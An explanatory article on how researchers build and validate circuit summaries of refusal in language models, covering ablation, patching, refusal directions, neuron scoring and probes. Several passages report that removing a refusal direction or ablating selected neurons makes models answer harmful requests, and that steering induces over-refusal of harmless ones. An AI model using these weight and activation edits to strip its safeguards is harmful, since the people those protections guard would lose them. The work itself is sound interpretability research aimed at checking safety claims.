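# Circuit summaries of safety-relevant behaviour in language models: how they are made and validated

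## What a circuit summary says about a model

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the computations inside a neural network produce its behaviour. Researchers in the field look for circuits, which are subsets of a model's internal parts, with the connections between them, that they believe produce particular behaviours, such as a chatbot's refusal to help with a crime. A circuit summary describes in a few sentences which parts make up the circuit, what each one does and what this implies about the model's behaviour.

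Developers and auditors want such accounts because behavioural testing, which feeds prompts to a model and grades the answers, has limits. It takes few resources and scales, but it covers a finite set of prompts, and two models can give the same answers for different reasons. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that behavioural tests are not enough for some jobs, such as finding intentions that outputs hide or verifying that a model lacks a capability, since a test can only confirm that a capability is present.

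If a circuit summary correctly identified the parts of a model that produce refusal, a developer could use it to check whether further training had left them intact, or discover that the whole safeguard depends on a few neurons. An auditor could use it to find out whether a model that passed a thousand refusal tests responds to the harm in a request or only to certain words. But *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) points out that an explanation can look plausible without matching the model's computation, so anyone who wants safety guarantees from a summary needs a way to validate it first.

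### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. Text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is often thousands of entries long. That vector starts the residual stream: the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output and from which later layers read. To "write" to the stream means to add a vector to it, and to "read" from it means to take it as input. Each layer contains an attention block and a feed-forward block, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Leaving aside a rescaling step, Barez and colleagues give the stream after layer $\ell$ as

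$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the token's starting vector and the other terms are the outputs of the two blocks in each layer so far. After the last layer the model converts the stream into a score, the logit, for every possible next token. Since the stream is a sum, researchers can ask what any one part contributed and take that contribution out again.

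An attention head copies information from some token positions to others. It compares a "query" vector from the receiving position with a "key" vector from each position it can draw on, and gives closer matches more weight. It then adds a weighted mix of vectors from those positions to the receiving one. MLPs work on each position separately, so if a word early in a prompt leads to a refusal that starts after the prompt ends, some head must have carried information from that word to a later position.

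A neuron is one hidden unit of an MLP, with a single activation value at each token. The MLP scales each neuron's fixed output vector by that activation and adds the result to the residual stream. "This neuron writes the refusal direction" literally means that the neuron's output vector points along that direction, which anyone with the weights can check.

A direction is a vector in activation space, and researchers treat how far an activation extends along it as a measure of some property. For an activation $h$ and a direction $r$ of length one, that extent is the dot product $r \cdot h$. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues described a refusal direction in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). Removing it makes a model refuse fewer harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. Researchers turned to directions partly because single neurons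 are hard to interpret, as one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the concepts have to share neurons.

Learned features are another answer to that problem. Researchers train an auxiliary network to represent a model's activations with a few active units out of many thousands, and the pattern each unit picks out is a learned feature. A sparse autoencoder uses the units to reconstruct an activation, while a transcoder uses them to predict an MLP's output from its input. A person or another language model then names each unit based on the texts that activate it most, for instance "requests for illegal instructions". The name is a guess, and the auxiliary network only approximates the original activations, so both can introduce errors into a circuit built from learned features.

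### Refusal and how researchers score it

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several reasons models decline requests: safety and content policy, missing capabilities (such as a text model asked to transcribe audio), missing information in the request, and over-refusal, where the model declines a harmless request that looks harmful. Circuit work has concentrated on the safety cases. Checking for over-refusal still matters, because researchers learn little about how a model handles harmful requests from an intervention that makes it refuse everything.

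The simplest way to score refusal is phrase matching. Arditi and colleagues compiled a list of stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "As an AI", and counted any response with at least one of them as a refusal. This method takes little compute and is easy to repeat. However, it wrongly counts responses that apologise and then comply, and it misses refusals that contain no stock phrase. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a taxonomy of refusals, has a category of implicit non-compliance in which the reader must infer the refusal, sometimes without any refusal marker.

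The alternative is to have a judge model label the response. The judge can be a classifier trained for the job or a general language model given instructions, and it needs rules for borderline cases. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts a response as a refusal if it is a vague deflection with no content, or if it stays on the harmful topic but omits the actionable specifics. It labels a response "ambiguous" if the model asks for clarification of a harmless but incomplete prompt. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) notes that a ready-made classifier's generic training data may not include the way a particular application refuses.

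Joad and colleagues checked both kinds of scorer against three human annotators on responses to 450 prompts, a mix of unsafe requests and harmless prompts that resemble them. On the 401 responses where the annotators agreed, the judge model matched them 96.3% of the time and phrase matching 90.0%. The annotators disagreed on the rest. For example, when asked how to annihilate bed bugs, one model replied that as an AI it could not give specific pest control advice, then offered general information. A difference of a few percentage points between two refusal rates can therefore come from the scorer alone.

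Scoring whether a response is harmful differs from scoring whether it is a refusal. Arditi and colleagues report both, using a second model to flag unsafe content. If an intervention damages a model so badly that it produces gibberish, phrase matching finds no refusal and the harm judge finds no harm. The refusal score then falls even though the model does not comply. Some studies use different scorers for different prompts. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, use a judge model for responses to harmful prompts and phrase matching for over-refusal.

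### Circuits and the interventions that test them

A transformer's computation forms a graph. The nodes are heads, MLPs, neurons or learned features, and the edges are the routes by which one node's output reaches another. A circuit is a piece of that graph. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) defines it more cautiously than most, as a sparse subset of parts or connections that, when preserved, recovers much of the model's performance "under a specified intervention and evaluation procedure". The definition needs this qualification because the same parts can recover performance under one intervention but not under another.

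Ablation replaces the activation of one part of a model with zero, an average or its value on another prompt, to see what changes. For example, a neuron might have an activation of 6 on every harmful prompt and 2 on every harmless one, in a test set with equal numbers of each. On a harmful prompt, zero ablation would set the activation to 0, and mean ablation would set it to 4, the test set average. Resampling ablation would use the activation from another prompt chosen at random, which would be 2 or 6.

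Zero ablation uses an arbitrary reference point, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) observes, whereas mean and resampling ablation remove what varies between prompts and keep what is constant. The invented neuron never falls below 2, so setting it to 0 gives later layers a value they never normally receive, and that alone might break refusal. Its average, 4, never occurs naturally either. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) considers resampling probably the most principled choice, since the model produces every inserted value naturally. But on a harmful prompt, about half the random draws insert another 6 and change nothing. Drawing only from harmless prompts always inserts 2, which is a sharper test of what the neuron contributes on harmful ones.

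Patching copies the activation of part of a model from one run into another. In an example from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), a researcher runs a model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the output of one MLP. The researcher then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", replaces that MLP's output with the saved one, and measures how far the logits move from "Rome" towards "Paris". The two prompts differ only in the landmark, so the patch tests what the MLP does with landmarks, not with grammar.

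For refusal, the pair of prompts might be "How do I steal a car?" and "How do I sell a car?". Patching from the harmless run into the harmful one ("noising") tests whether a part is necessary, by checking whether refusal stops. Patching from the harmful run into the harmless one ("denoising") tests whether the part is sufficient, by checking whether refusal appears. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two tests are not symmetric. If refusal needs both part A and part B, breaking either one stops it, but inserting only one does not produce it. If either A or B is enough, inserting either one produces refusal, but breaking only one has no effect because the other still works.

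Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs: $h' = h + \alpha r$. Removing a direction subtracts the activation's component along it: $h' = h - (r \cdot h)\,r$. In two dimensions, with $h = (3, 4)$ and $r = (1, 0)$, that component is 3, so removal leaves $(0, 4)$. Steering with $\alpha = 2$ gives $(5, 4)$. The researcher chooses the strength $\alpha$. Joad and colleagues, for example, look for the smallest value that brings refusal of harmful prompts to at least 90% while keeping over-refusal under a set limit.

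### An invented summary and its six claims

Here is a circuit summary of the usual kind. It is invented, and Model M does not exist.

> Model M refuses harmful requests because neurons in layers 14 to 16 write a refusal direction that two heads in layer 20 read. Removing this direction stops the model from refusing them.

A circuit summary makes or implies six claims, though it reads like a single finding, and each claim needs its own experiment. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) warns against the common mistake of treating evidence for one claim as evidence for another. Information can be present in a part of the model, or changing that part can change the output, without the model using that information to produce the behaviour.

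1. These parts respond to harmful requests. The experiment is a comparison. Researchers run the model on matched harmful and harmless prompts and see whether the activations differ. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, take refusal as their worked example. On their account a correlation of this kind supports "Refusal is decodable from this layer", but does not support the claim that the layer computes refusal. The neurons might simply respond to violent vocabulary.

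2. The parts are necessary. Researchers ablate them on harmful prompts and count the refusals that remain. Barez and colleagues also ask for a comparison with randomly chosen parts of matched size, and for a measurement of specificity: whether the ablation damages refusal more than unrelated behaviours. The only experiment in the invented summary belongs here, and it concerns the direction alone. Removing the direction throughout the model leaves open whether the neurons in layers 14 to 16 are its main source, and whether these two heads matter more than any others that read it.

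3. The parts are sufficient. The word "because" suggests as much, though the summary offers no test of it. Researchers would patch the neurons' activations from a harmful run into a harmless one and see whether the model refuses. For the direction, they would steer harmless prompts along it.

4. Each part has the stated role. "Write" and "read" are claims about connections. To test the writing, researchers compare the neurons' output vectors with the direction, then ablate the neurons and measure how far the stream still extends along it after layer 16. To test the reading they need path patching, which lets a change reach one chosen part and nothing else downstream. They would alter the direction only where it enters the two heads. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, adds a harder test for claims about what a head's activation carries: move the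 activation into a different prompt and see whether its supposed content comes with it. That test needs matched controls, because a patch can shift the output just by carrying over general context.

5. The summary leaves out nothing important. This takes two tests of the circuit as a whole. Ablating everything outside it shows how much refusal the circuit can sustain (faithfulness), and ablating the circuit itself shows how much refusal disappears (completeness). A summary can be right about every part it names and still fail. A third head, in layer 22, might read the same direction and take over once the two in layer 20 are gone. The result also depends on the kind of ablation, a point that *CircuitKIT* (2026), which describes a software toolkit for circuit analysis, makes in its introduction for newcomers. A summary that reports a faithfulness figure should therefore name the ablation behind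 it.

6. The account holds for other prompts and models. The phrase "harmful requests" has no limits, but every experiment uses some particular set of prompts, and Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching supports no conclusion outside that set. The remedy is to repeat the experiments on new topics, paraphrases, other languages and requests that disguise their purpose. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, propose a check within the original set as well: whether mostly the same parts recur from one example to the next. Otherwise the combined circuit may describe few of the individual cases. Carrying the summary over to another model takes a further step, since layer 20 of Model M need not correspond to layer 20 of anything else. What researchers could look for is the arrangement, in which neurons in earlier layers write a direction and a few later heads read it.

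## Comparing activations to score directions and neurons

The easiest of the six claims to test is that certain parts of a model respond to harmful requests, because the test only requires ordinary runs of the model on harmful and harmless prompts. Researchers record the activations at a fixed position, usually the last token before the model answers, and use the differences between the two sets of prompts to score each direction or neuron. Which parts are identified depends on the scoring rule.

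### The difference-in-means direction

For a chosen layer and token position, let $h(x)$ be the residual stream activation on prompt $x$, $H$ the set of harmful prompts and $B$ the set of harmless ones. The difference-in-means direction is the average activation on one set minus the average on the other:

$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h(x)$$

Suppose activations have only two entries and each set has two prompts. The harmful prompts give $(2, 0)$ and $(4, 2)$, with mean $(3, 1)$. The harmless prompts give $(0, 2)$ and $(2, 0)$, with mean $(1, 1)$. Then $r = (3, 1) - (1, 1) = (2, 0)$. The second entry varies from prompt to prompt, but its average is the same in both sets, so it cancels. One harmful and one harmless prompt share the activation $(2, 0)$, so the direction can't sort every prompt correctly even though the averages clearly differ.

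Anything else that differs on average between the sets also ends up in $r$. If the second entry tracked prompt length and the harmful prompts were longer, their mean might be $(3, 2)$, and $r$ would become $(2, 1)$, a mixture of harm and length. Arditi and colleagues used 128 harmful instructions from datasets of harmful requests and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, so the sets could differ in style as well as harm. Matched pairs reduce this problem. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra, 2026) lists pairs such as a question about hacking into an email account and one about setting up an email account, though other pairs are looser, such as making a fake ID and making a paper airplane.

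The choice of layer and position matters too. Arditi and colleagues computed a vector for every layer and for every position in the template text that follows the user's request. A model with 32 layers and five such positions would have 160 candidate vectors. They chose one by testing the effects of removing and adding each candidate on a separate set of prompts, so their refusal direction, unlike a plain difference in means, had already passed a causal test.

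### Scoring single neurons

The same subtraction works for one neuron at a time. If $\bar a_j^{\,H}$ and $\bar a_j^{\,B}$ are neuron $j$'s average activations on the two sets, its score is

$$\delta_j = \bar a_j^{\,H} - \bar a_j^{\,B}$$

The top-$k$ rule keeps the $k$ neurons with the largest $|\delta_j|$. If the scores are 5, −3, 1 and 0.2 and $k = 2$, it keeps the neurons with scores 5 and −3. The neuron with score −3 is more active on harmless prompts, but the rule keeps it because only the size of the score counts, not its sign. The rule always returns $k$ neurons, even if none of them matter for refusal.

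A neuron's effect also depends on its output vector, $w_j$. Let $u$ be the direction in the residual stream that raises the logit of a refusing first word relative to a compliant one. Leaving aside rescaling and any effects through later layers, replacing the neuron's activation on harmful prompts with its harmless average lowers this refusal margin by $\delta_j\,(w_j \cdot u)$ on average. Here are two invented neurons:

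| Neuron | Harmful average | Harmless average | $\delta_j$ | $w_j \cdot u$ | Drop in refusal margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 8 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| B | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Neuron A has eight times the score of neuron B but only one twenty-fifth of B's effect. Neuron A might track violent vocabulary, which later layers use to write about the topic whether or not the model refuses.

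A neuron can also matter when its activation doesn't differ between harmful and harmless prompts. Suppose neuron C has an activation of 5 on every prompt, with $w_C \cdot u = 1$. Its score is zero, and replacing its activation with the harmless average changes nothing. But setting its activation to zero lowers the margin by 5, which could be enough to stop a refusal.

Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, found a similar gap between activation size and effect in real models. They studied rows of weight matrices, each of which produces one number in a layer's output and so is not quite a neuron in the sense used here. They ranked the rows of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B by average activation size and set the lowest-ranked 30% to zero. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose to about 140,000, whereas removing the least important rows should have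 done limited damage. When they chose the rows with integrated gradients, which estimates each row's contribution to the output, perplexity stayed just under 100. The activation ranking was almost identical whether they computed it from 8 text samples or 128, so a ranking can be very repeatable and still misidentify which parts matter.

They then tried to make the model refuse more by zeroing rows that favour compliance. Zeroing rows chosen by estimated contribution, comparing harmful with harmless prompts, raised refusal of hate-related prompts from 49% to over 80%. Zeroing the rows with the largest activations instead lowered it from 49% to 12%. This shows that a large activation does not reliably indicate what a part does for refusal. It does not show that $\delta_j$ fails in the same way, because the activation score used here is a plain magnitude, not a difference between harmful and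 harmless prompts.

There may also be more than one good list. Eswar and colleagues estimated contributions with two methods, whose top 1% lists overlapped by only 3 to 6%, but zeroing the entries on either list made the model refuse. A researcher who used only one method might have described its list as the mechanism.

Scoring on harmful prompts alone works even worse. In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) scored units in the attention layers by how much deactivating each one shifts the model's output representation, and kept the top 3% in each layer. They did this for jailbreak prompts (harmful requests worded to get round a model's safeguards) and for ordinary prompts, and the two lists overlapped by more than 90%. Most of the high-scoring units were involved in general language processing, so the researchers removed from the jailbreak list every unit that was also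 on the ordinary list and studied the rest.

### Other ways to score a neuron

Instead of comparing two sets of prompts, researchers can compare two models. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, took a model before and after safety training and ran both versions on the same text. For each neuron they computed the root mean square of the activation difference over the $N$ tokens of the responses:

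$$s_j = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\left(a_j^{\text{aligned}}(t) - a_j^{\text{unaligned}}(t)\right)^2}$$

If a neuron's activations on two tokens are 3 and 0 in the aligned model and 1 and 2 in the unaligned one, the differences are 2 and −2. Their average is zero, but $s_j$ is 2, so this score detects changes that cancel out in a difference in means.

Because both models process the same words, differences in topic or phrasing cannot produce a high score. However, the score reflects everything that safety training changed, not only what affects safety. Chen and colleagues found that the top neurons for safety overlapped substantially with the top neurons for helpfulness. The comparison also requires neuron $j$ to mean the same thing in both models. Chen and colleagues ensured this by using a form of training that only rescales MLP activations and leaves the original weights unchanged,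 but most released models are not safety-trained this way.

Another score uses how often a neuron is active instead of how strongly. *SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the probability that a neuron is active on a harmful prompt minus the probability that it is active on a benign one. A neuron that is active on 90% of harmful prompts and 20% of benign ones scores 0.7. A neuron that is always active scores zero, even if its activation is ten times as strong on harmful prompts.

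Yu and colleagues credit this score to Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, but that paper defines it differently. Zhao and colleagues deactivate a neuron and measure how much the layer's output changes. They call it a "safety neuron" if the change exceeds a set threshold on every harmful query. This is already an intervention, though it measures a change inside the model, not in refusal. The definition includes no harmless prompts, so general-purpose neurons could qualify, as the overlap that Zhang and colleagues found would suggest. But Zhao and colleagues report that deactivating their safety neurons barely reduced scores on general knowledge and mathematics tests, which would be unlikely if most of those neurons were general-purpose.

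The choice of score also affects where refusal appears to be located. Zhao and colleagues place 77% of the safety neurons of Llama-2-7B-Chat in attention layers, and conclude that the first several layers of a model handle safety together. Herring and colleagues, who score only MLP neurons and use the difference in means, find theirs mostly in the last few layers. The two studies used different models, so their results do not directly contradict each other. Still, a summary that gives a location should also give the score and the types of components searched.

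### Probes and their controls

A linear probe is a classifier trained on a model's activations. It computes a weighted sum of an activation's entries and predicts a label, such as "harmful" or "harmless", based on whether the sum is above a threshold. A probe can be accurate even if the model doesn't represent harm, because activations have so many entries that some weighted sum may separate the labels by chance.

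A linear probe can fit its training prompts perfectly even when the labels are meaningless, if there are fewer prompts than entries in each activation. This is because a flat boundary in $d$ dimensions can separate any two-way labelling of $d + 1$ points, unless the points happen to align. In a plane, for example, a straight line can separate any such labelling of three points that do not lie on one line. Activations often have thousands of entries, and many probing studies use fewer prompts than that.

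Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, tested this with 48 prompts and activations of 4,096 entries. The paper studied political censorship in Chinese language models, but the same arithmetic applies to refusal. Probes separated politically sensitive prompts from matched controls with 100% accuracy in all nine models. When Frank randomly shuffled the labels, the probes in Qwen3-8B still reached 100% from the third layer onward. Probes for unrelated pairs of topics, such as food and technology, also reached 100%.

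Shuffled labels become a useful control when researchers test the probe on prompts it was not trained on. On those prompts, accuracy fell to about 50% with shuffled labels, no better than guessing, but was 73 to 100% with the real labels, depending on the model. The probe therefore learned something from the real labels that carried over to new prompts.

Holding out a whole category is a harder test because the probe can't rely on vocabulary from a topic it was trained on. Frank trained probes on five sensitive topics and tested them on the sixth, for example leaving out all prompts about Tiananmen Square and then testing on those. Mean accuracy at each model's best layer was 94 to 100% across eight models. These figures are somewhat optimistic, since each test used only two to eight prompts and Frank picked the best layer after seeing the results. In GLM-4-9B, from the Chinese company Zhipu,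 accuracy was 95% at the best layer but averaged 79% over a band of middle and later layers chosen in advance. For refusal, an equivalent test would train a probe on requests about fraud and weapons and test it on requests about stalking.

Passing this test shows that the model holds general information about the concept. Frank ranks it second among four levels of evidence, above fitting the training prompts and below causal interventions and the study of how those interventions fail. *How Alignment Routes* (2026) examines what happens after detection in a case study of Qwen3-8B. In that model, the detection signal forms at layers 15 and 16.

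Labels can also come from the model's behaviour instead of the prompt's content. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) labelled prompts by whether the model refused them, so that the probe would detect refusal and not topics such as weapons. They did this for ten vision-language models, which take images as well as text. But they kept only harmful prompts that the model refused and safe prompts that it answered. Harm and refusal always occur together in that sample, so a probe cannot distinguish them. Doing so would also require harmful prompts that the model answered and safe prompts that it refused.

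They then scored each neuron with Cohen's $d$, the difference in means divided by the neuron's typical spread within each set, and gave the score the sign of the probe's weight. If neuron A above has a spread of 8 and neuron B a spread of 0.25, their $d$ values are 1 and 4, which reverses their ranking. The new order happens to match their effects in this example, but $d$ doesn't account for output vectors either.

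Li and colleagues state that probing cannot establish causality, and they use the scores to decide what to patch. Scoring cut about a million candidates per model to between 1,800 and 2,300, and patching confirmed 48 to 130 neurons for text. They patched candidates in ranked order within a fixed budget, so some of the unconfirmed candidates were never tested.

### Contrastive neuron attribution in 16 models

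Herring and colleagues made the largest claim for a plain difference in means. Their method, contrastive neuron attribution, records every MLP neuron's activation at the last token and computes $\delta_j$. It excludes neurons that are among the most active on at least 80% of varied prompts, then keeps the top 0.1% across all layers. They test the selected neurons by multiplying their activations by a chosen number, where 0 ablates the neurons, 1 leaves them unchanged and 2 doubles their activations.

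They applied this to 16 models: four sizes of Llama and four of Qwen2.5, from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, each in a base and an instruct version. A base model has learned only to continue text, while an instruct model has had further training to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. For the main test they selected neurons using 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts. They then measured refusal on the 100 harmful prompts of JBB-Behaviors, a standard jailbreak benchmark. These are the results for the instruct models:

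| Instruct model | Refusal before | Refusal after | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 90% | 34% | 62% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 84% | 47% | 44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 34% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 86% | 18% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 93% | 12% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90% | 58% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87% | 2% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 78% | 8% | 90% |

Herring and colleagues summarise this as a reduction in refusal of over 50%, consistent across all sizes and architectures. Mean refusal fell from 87% to 27%, but the relative reductions in two of the eight models were only 44% and 36%. In a separate comparison, where they selected neurons from fewer prompts, refusal fell by more than half in every instruct model. Qwen2.5-3B's refusal rate fell from 93% to 34% in that comparison and from 90% to 58% in the main test.

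The two sets of results also disagree before any ablation. Llama-3.2-1B refused 90% of harmful prompts in one and 43% in the other. Herring and colleagues attribute such gaps to the smaller set of prompts used to select neurons, but that cannot affect an unaltered model. Something else must have differed, perhaps the scorer or the prompt format.

A lower refusal rate did not always mean a more harmful response. The researchers also had a judge model rate responses with the StrongREJECT rubric, from 0 (refused) to 1 (compliant). The Llama models' refusal rates fell by 54 percentage points on average, but their rubric scores rose by only 6%. The Qwen models' refusal rates fell by 67 points, and their scores rose by 31%. It is unclear whether the score increases are points on the scale or relative changes, but the Llama increase is small either way. Many of the Llama responses probably stopped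 looking like refusals without giving much harmful help.

The keyword classifier caused a different problem in the comparison with contrastive activation addition, a steering method that alters the whole residual stream. At full strength, this method made several models produce repetitive nonsense, and the classifier counted some of it as refusal. Qwen2.5-72B therefore has a recorded refusal rate of 98% under an intervention meant to stop it refusing. The error makes contrastive activation addition look worse at reducing refusal than it was. Under neuron ablation, repetition stayed low, and accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, stayed within one point of normal.

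The paper's larger argument depends on its results for base models. Herring and colleagues found neurons with similar differences in these models too, again mostly in late layers, and report that ablating them left refusal unchanged. They conclude that later training turns an existing structure into a "refusal gate". If that is right, the base models are a clear example of high scores without the behaviour.

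Herring and colleagues' own figures make the case less clear-cut. Four of the eight base models refused about 5% of prompts or fewer before ablation, so there was almost no refusal to remove. In some of the models that refused more often, refusal fell after ablation, from 35% to 21% in Qwen2.5-72B and from 12% to 3% in Llama-3.1-70B. Doubling the activations is a better test, since it could create refusals where there were none. In the paper's printed examples, doubling made an instruct model refuse more firmly and produced no refusal in base models, but these examples cover only one prompt and two pairs of models.

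The "existing structure" is also less specific than the phrase suggests. In the two pairs examined closely, only 8.5% and 14% of the instruct model's top 200 refusal neurons were also in the base model's top 200. Both models' top neurons are concentrated in late layers, but that concentration appears equally when the prompts contrast capital cities or grammatical agreement, so it is weak evidence about refusal in particular. Activations may be larger in late layers, which would raise late-layer neurons in any ranking by raw difference. Li and colleagues guard against this by standardising scores within each layer.

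Herring and colleagues report no control with randomly chosen neurons. Chen and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues each ran one for their own neurons and saw little effect from random sets, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain drops this large. A stricter control would draw random neurons with similar activation sizes from the same late layers. Without it, the ablations show that the selected neurons matter in most of the instruct models, but not how much of the effect comes from selecting neurons by score rather than from the layers they are in.

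### What a high score supports

Suppose the neurons in layers 14 to 16 of the invented Model M had the highest scores. We could then state in the summary that these neurons are more active, on average, on the harmful prompts tested than on the harmless ones. Using matched pairs would make it less likely that wording explains the difference, and finding the same difference in held-out categories would show that it extends beyond a few topics. We could not yet state that the model refuses because of these neurons, since neuron A would pass all these checks.

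Scores are still useful for choosing which neurons to patch, because patching a million neurons one at a time is impractical. But a neuron like B, with a low score and a large effect, may never be chosen. Every part of a circuit found this way could therefore pass its causal test even if the circuit lacked other parts that the model needs in order to refuse.

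## Removing and adding the refusal direction

Taking a difference in means at every layer and token position can produce more than a hundred candidate directions, and the scores alone don't show whether any of them affects refusal. Researchers test this by removing a direction from the activations, or adding it, and counting refusals. Arditi and colleagues did both in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Later researchers have mostly reproduced the effect on refusal but disagree about what it means.

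### Choosing one direction from many candidates

Directional ablation is the removal step given earlier, $h' = h - (\hat r \cdot h)\,\hat r$, where $\hat r$ is the difference in means $r$ scaled to length one. In the two-dimensional example of the previous section, $r$ was $(2, 0)$, so $\hat r = (1, 0)$. The average harmful activation, $(3, 1)$, has a component of 3 along $\hat r$, and removing it leaves $(0, 1)$. The average harmless activation, $(1, 1)$, also becomes $(0, 1)$, so the two averages no longer differ. Adding $r$ to the original average harmless activation gives $(1, 1) + (2, 0) = (3, 1)$, which is the average harmful activation.

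Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction at every layer and token position, because later layers could otherwise reintroduce it. In the experiments where they added the direction, they did so only at the layer it came from.

To choose among the candidates, they tried each one on 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts kept aside for this purpose. Generating full responses for every candidate would have taken too long, so they looked only at the first token. Let $P$ be the total probability of the tokens that usually begin a model's refusals, such as "I" in Llama-3. Their refusal metric is the log-odds:

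$$m = \log\frac{P}{1-P}$$

It is 0 when $P$ is 50% and about 2.2 when $P$ is 90%. A candidate had to meet three conditions:

- Adding it to harmless prompts had to bring the average $m$ above 0, so that a refusal became the likelier opening.
- Removing it on harmless prompts had to leave the next-token probabilities almost unchanged, with a KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) below 0.1. This excludes directions whose removal damages the model in general.
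- It had to come from the first 80% of the layers. A direction near the end might encode only the word "I", and removing it would block the usual opening of a refusal without touching the computation that led there.

The chosen direction was the one whose removal gave the lowest average $m$ on harmful prompts, among the candidates that passed. It came from layer 21 of 80 in Llama-2 70B and from layer 62 of 80 in Qwen 72B. Some of the chosen directions only just passed. In Llama-3 70B, adding the direction to harmless prompts gave an average $m$ of 0.13, or a refusal probability of about 53%, while in Llama-3 8B it gave 7.7, or more than 99.9%.

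The selected directions were then tested on new prompts. Before any intervention, the models refused nearly all of the 100 harmful requests in JBB-Behaviors. Removing the direction made the models refuse less often and give unsafe answers, while adding it made them refuse harmless requests. For instance, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous.

The damage to other abilities was small. Scores on general benchmarks fell by less than 1% on average, with a few larger drops, such as six points in mathematics for Qwen 7B. But all 13 models lost between one and six points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Its questions cover conspiracies and stereotypes, so some are close to topics that models refuse.

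The effect of removing the direction also varied with the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before the user's message. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, Llama-2 7B without the direction gave harmful answers to 80% of requests when it had no system prompt, but only 23% with its default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines. For Qwen 7B, the rates were 75% without a system prompt and 79% with one, and using Llama-2's system prompt changed little. So in Llama-2, at least, something other than this direction can keep the answers safe.

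### Control, uniqueness and meaning

People often conflate three claims about the refusal direction. The control claim is that removing a particular direction reduces refusal and adding it causes refusal. The uniqueness claim is that no other direction does this. The meaning claim is that the direction represents harmfulness.

Arditi and colleagues' experiments support the claim that the direction controls refusal. They designed their search to pick one direction per model, so its result is not evidence that the other candidates would have failed. They describe the work as an existence proof, although the phrase "single direction" in their paper's title is easy to read as a claim of uniqueness. They also acknowledge that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger", or might resist any simple interpretation.

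### Zero is not a neutral value

*Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function* (Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose, 2024) accepts the control claim but disputes what it means to remove a direction. Directional ablation sets the component along the direction to zero, which assumes that zero means "no refusal". The harmless average in the example has a component of 1, so zero overshoots it slightly. If every activation had an extra 10 in its first entry, the averages would be $(13, 1)$ and $(11, 1)$. The difference in means would still be $(2, 0)$, but ablation would move both averages to $(0, 1)$, far from anything the model normally produces. Zero ablation of a neuron has the same problem.

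Their remedy is to put back the harmless average's component. If $\mu_B$ is the harmless average, the corrected intervention is

$$h' = h - (\hat r \cdot h)\,\hat r + (\hat r \cdot \mu_B)\,\hat r + \alpha r$$

With $\alpha = 0$, the harmful average $(13, 1)$ now becomes $(11, 1)$, the harmless average. With $\alpha = 1$, both averages become $(13, 1)$. This operation is an affine function, meaning a linear function plus a constant.

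Marshall and colleagues tested the correction on ten models. The difference was clearest in a version of RWKV, a recurrent network, where plain ablation produced strings of numbers and word fragments while the corrected version produced coherent text. In Llama-3 8B, the correction made refusal depend much less on whether the prompt was harmful. However, it gave nearly complete control over refusal only at $\alpha = -0.5$ and $\alpha = 1.5$, not at 0 and 1 as the formula implies. The researchers suggest that the direction may be slightly wrong, or that removing it doesn't erase all the information about refusal.

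The RWKV failure is one case, and Arditi and colleagues' limit on output changes for harmless prompts would probably have ruled out a direction that did so much damage. Still, a summary that reports "removing the direction" should give the value that replaced it.

### One direction or several

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that the refusal direction is not unique. They found directions by starting from a random vector and adjusting it with gradient descent, rather than by averaging activations. They trained each vector so that removing it would make the model answer harmful prompts but leave its responses to harmless prompts unchanged, and adding it would make the model refuse harmless prompts. The resulting directions controlled refusal about as well as the difference in means, or better, and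 the drop in TruthfulQA score was around 40% smaller.

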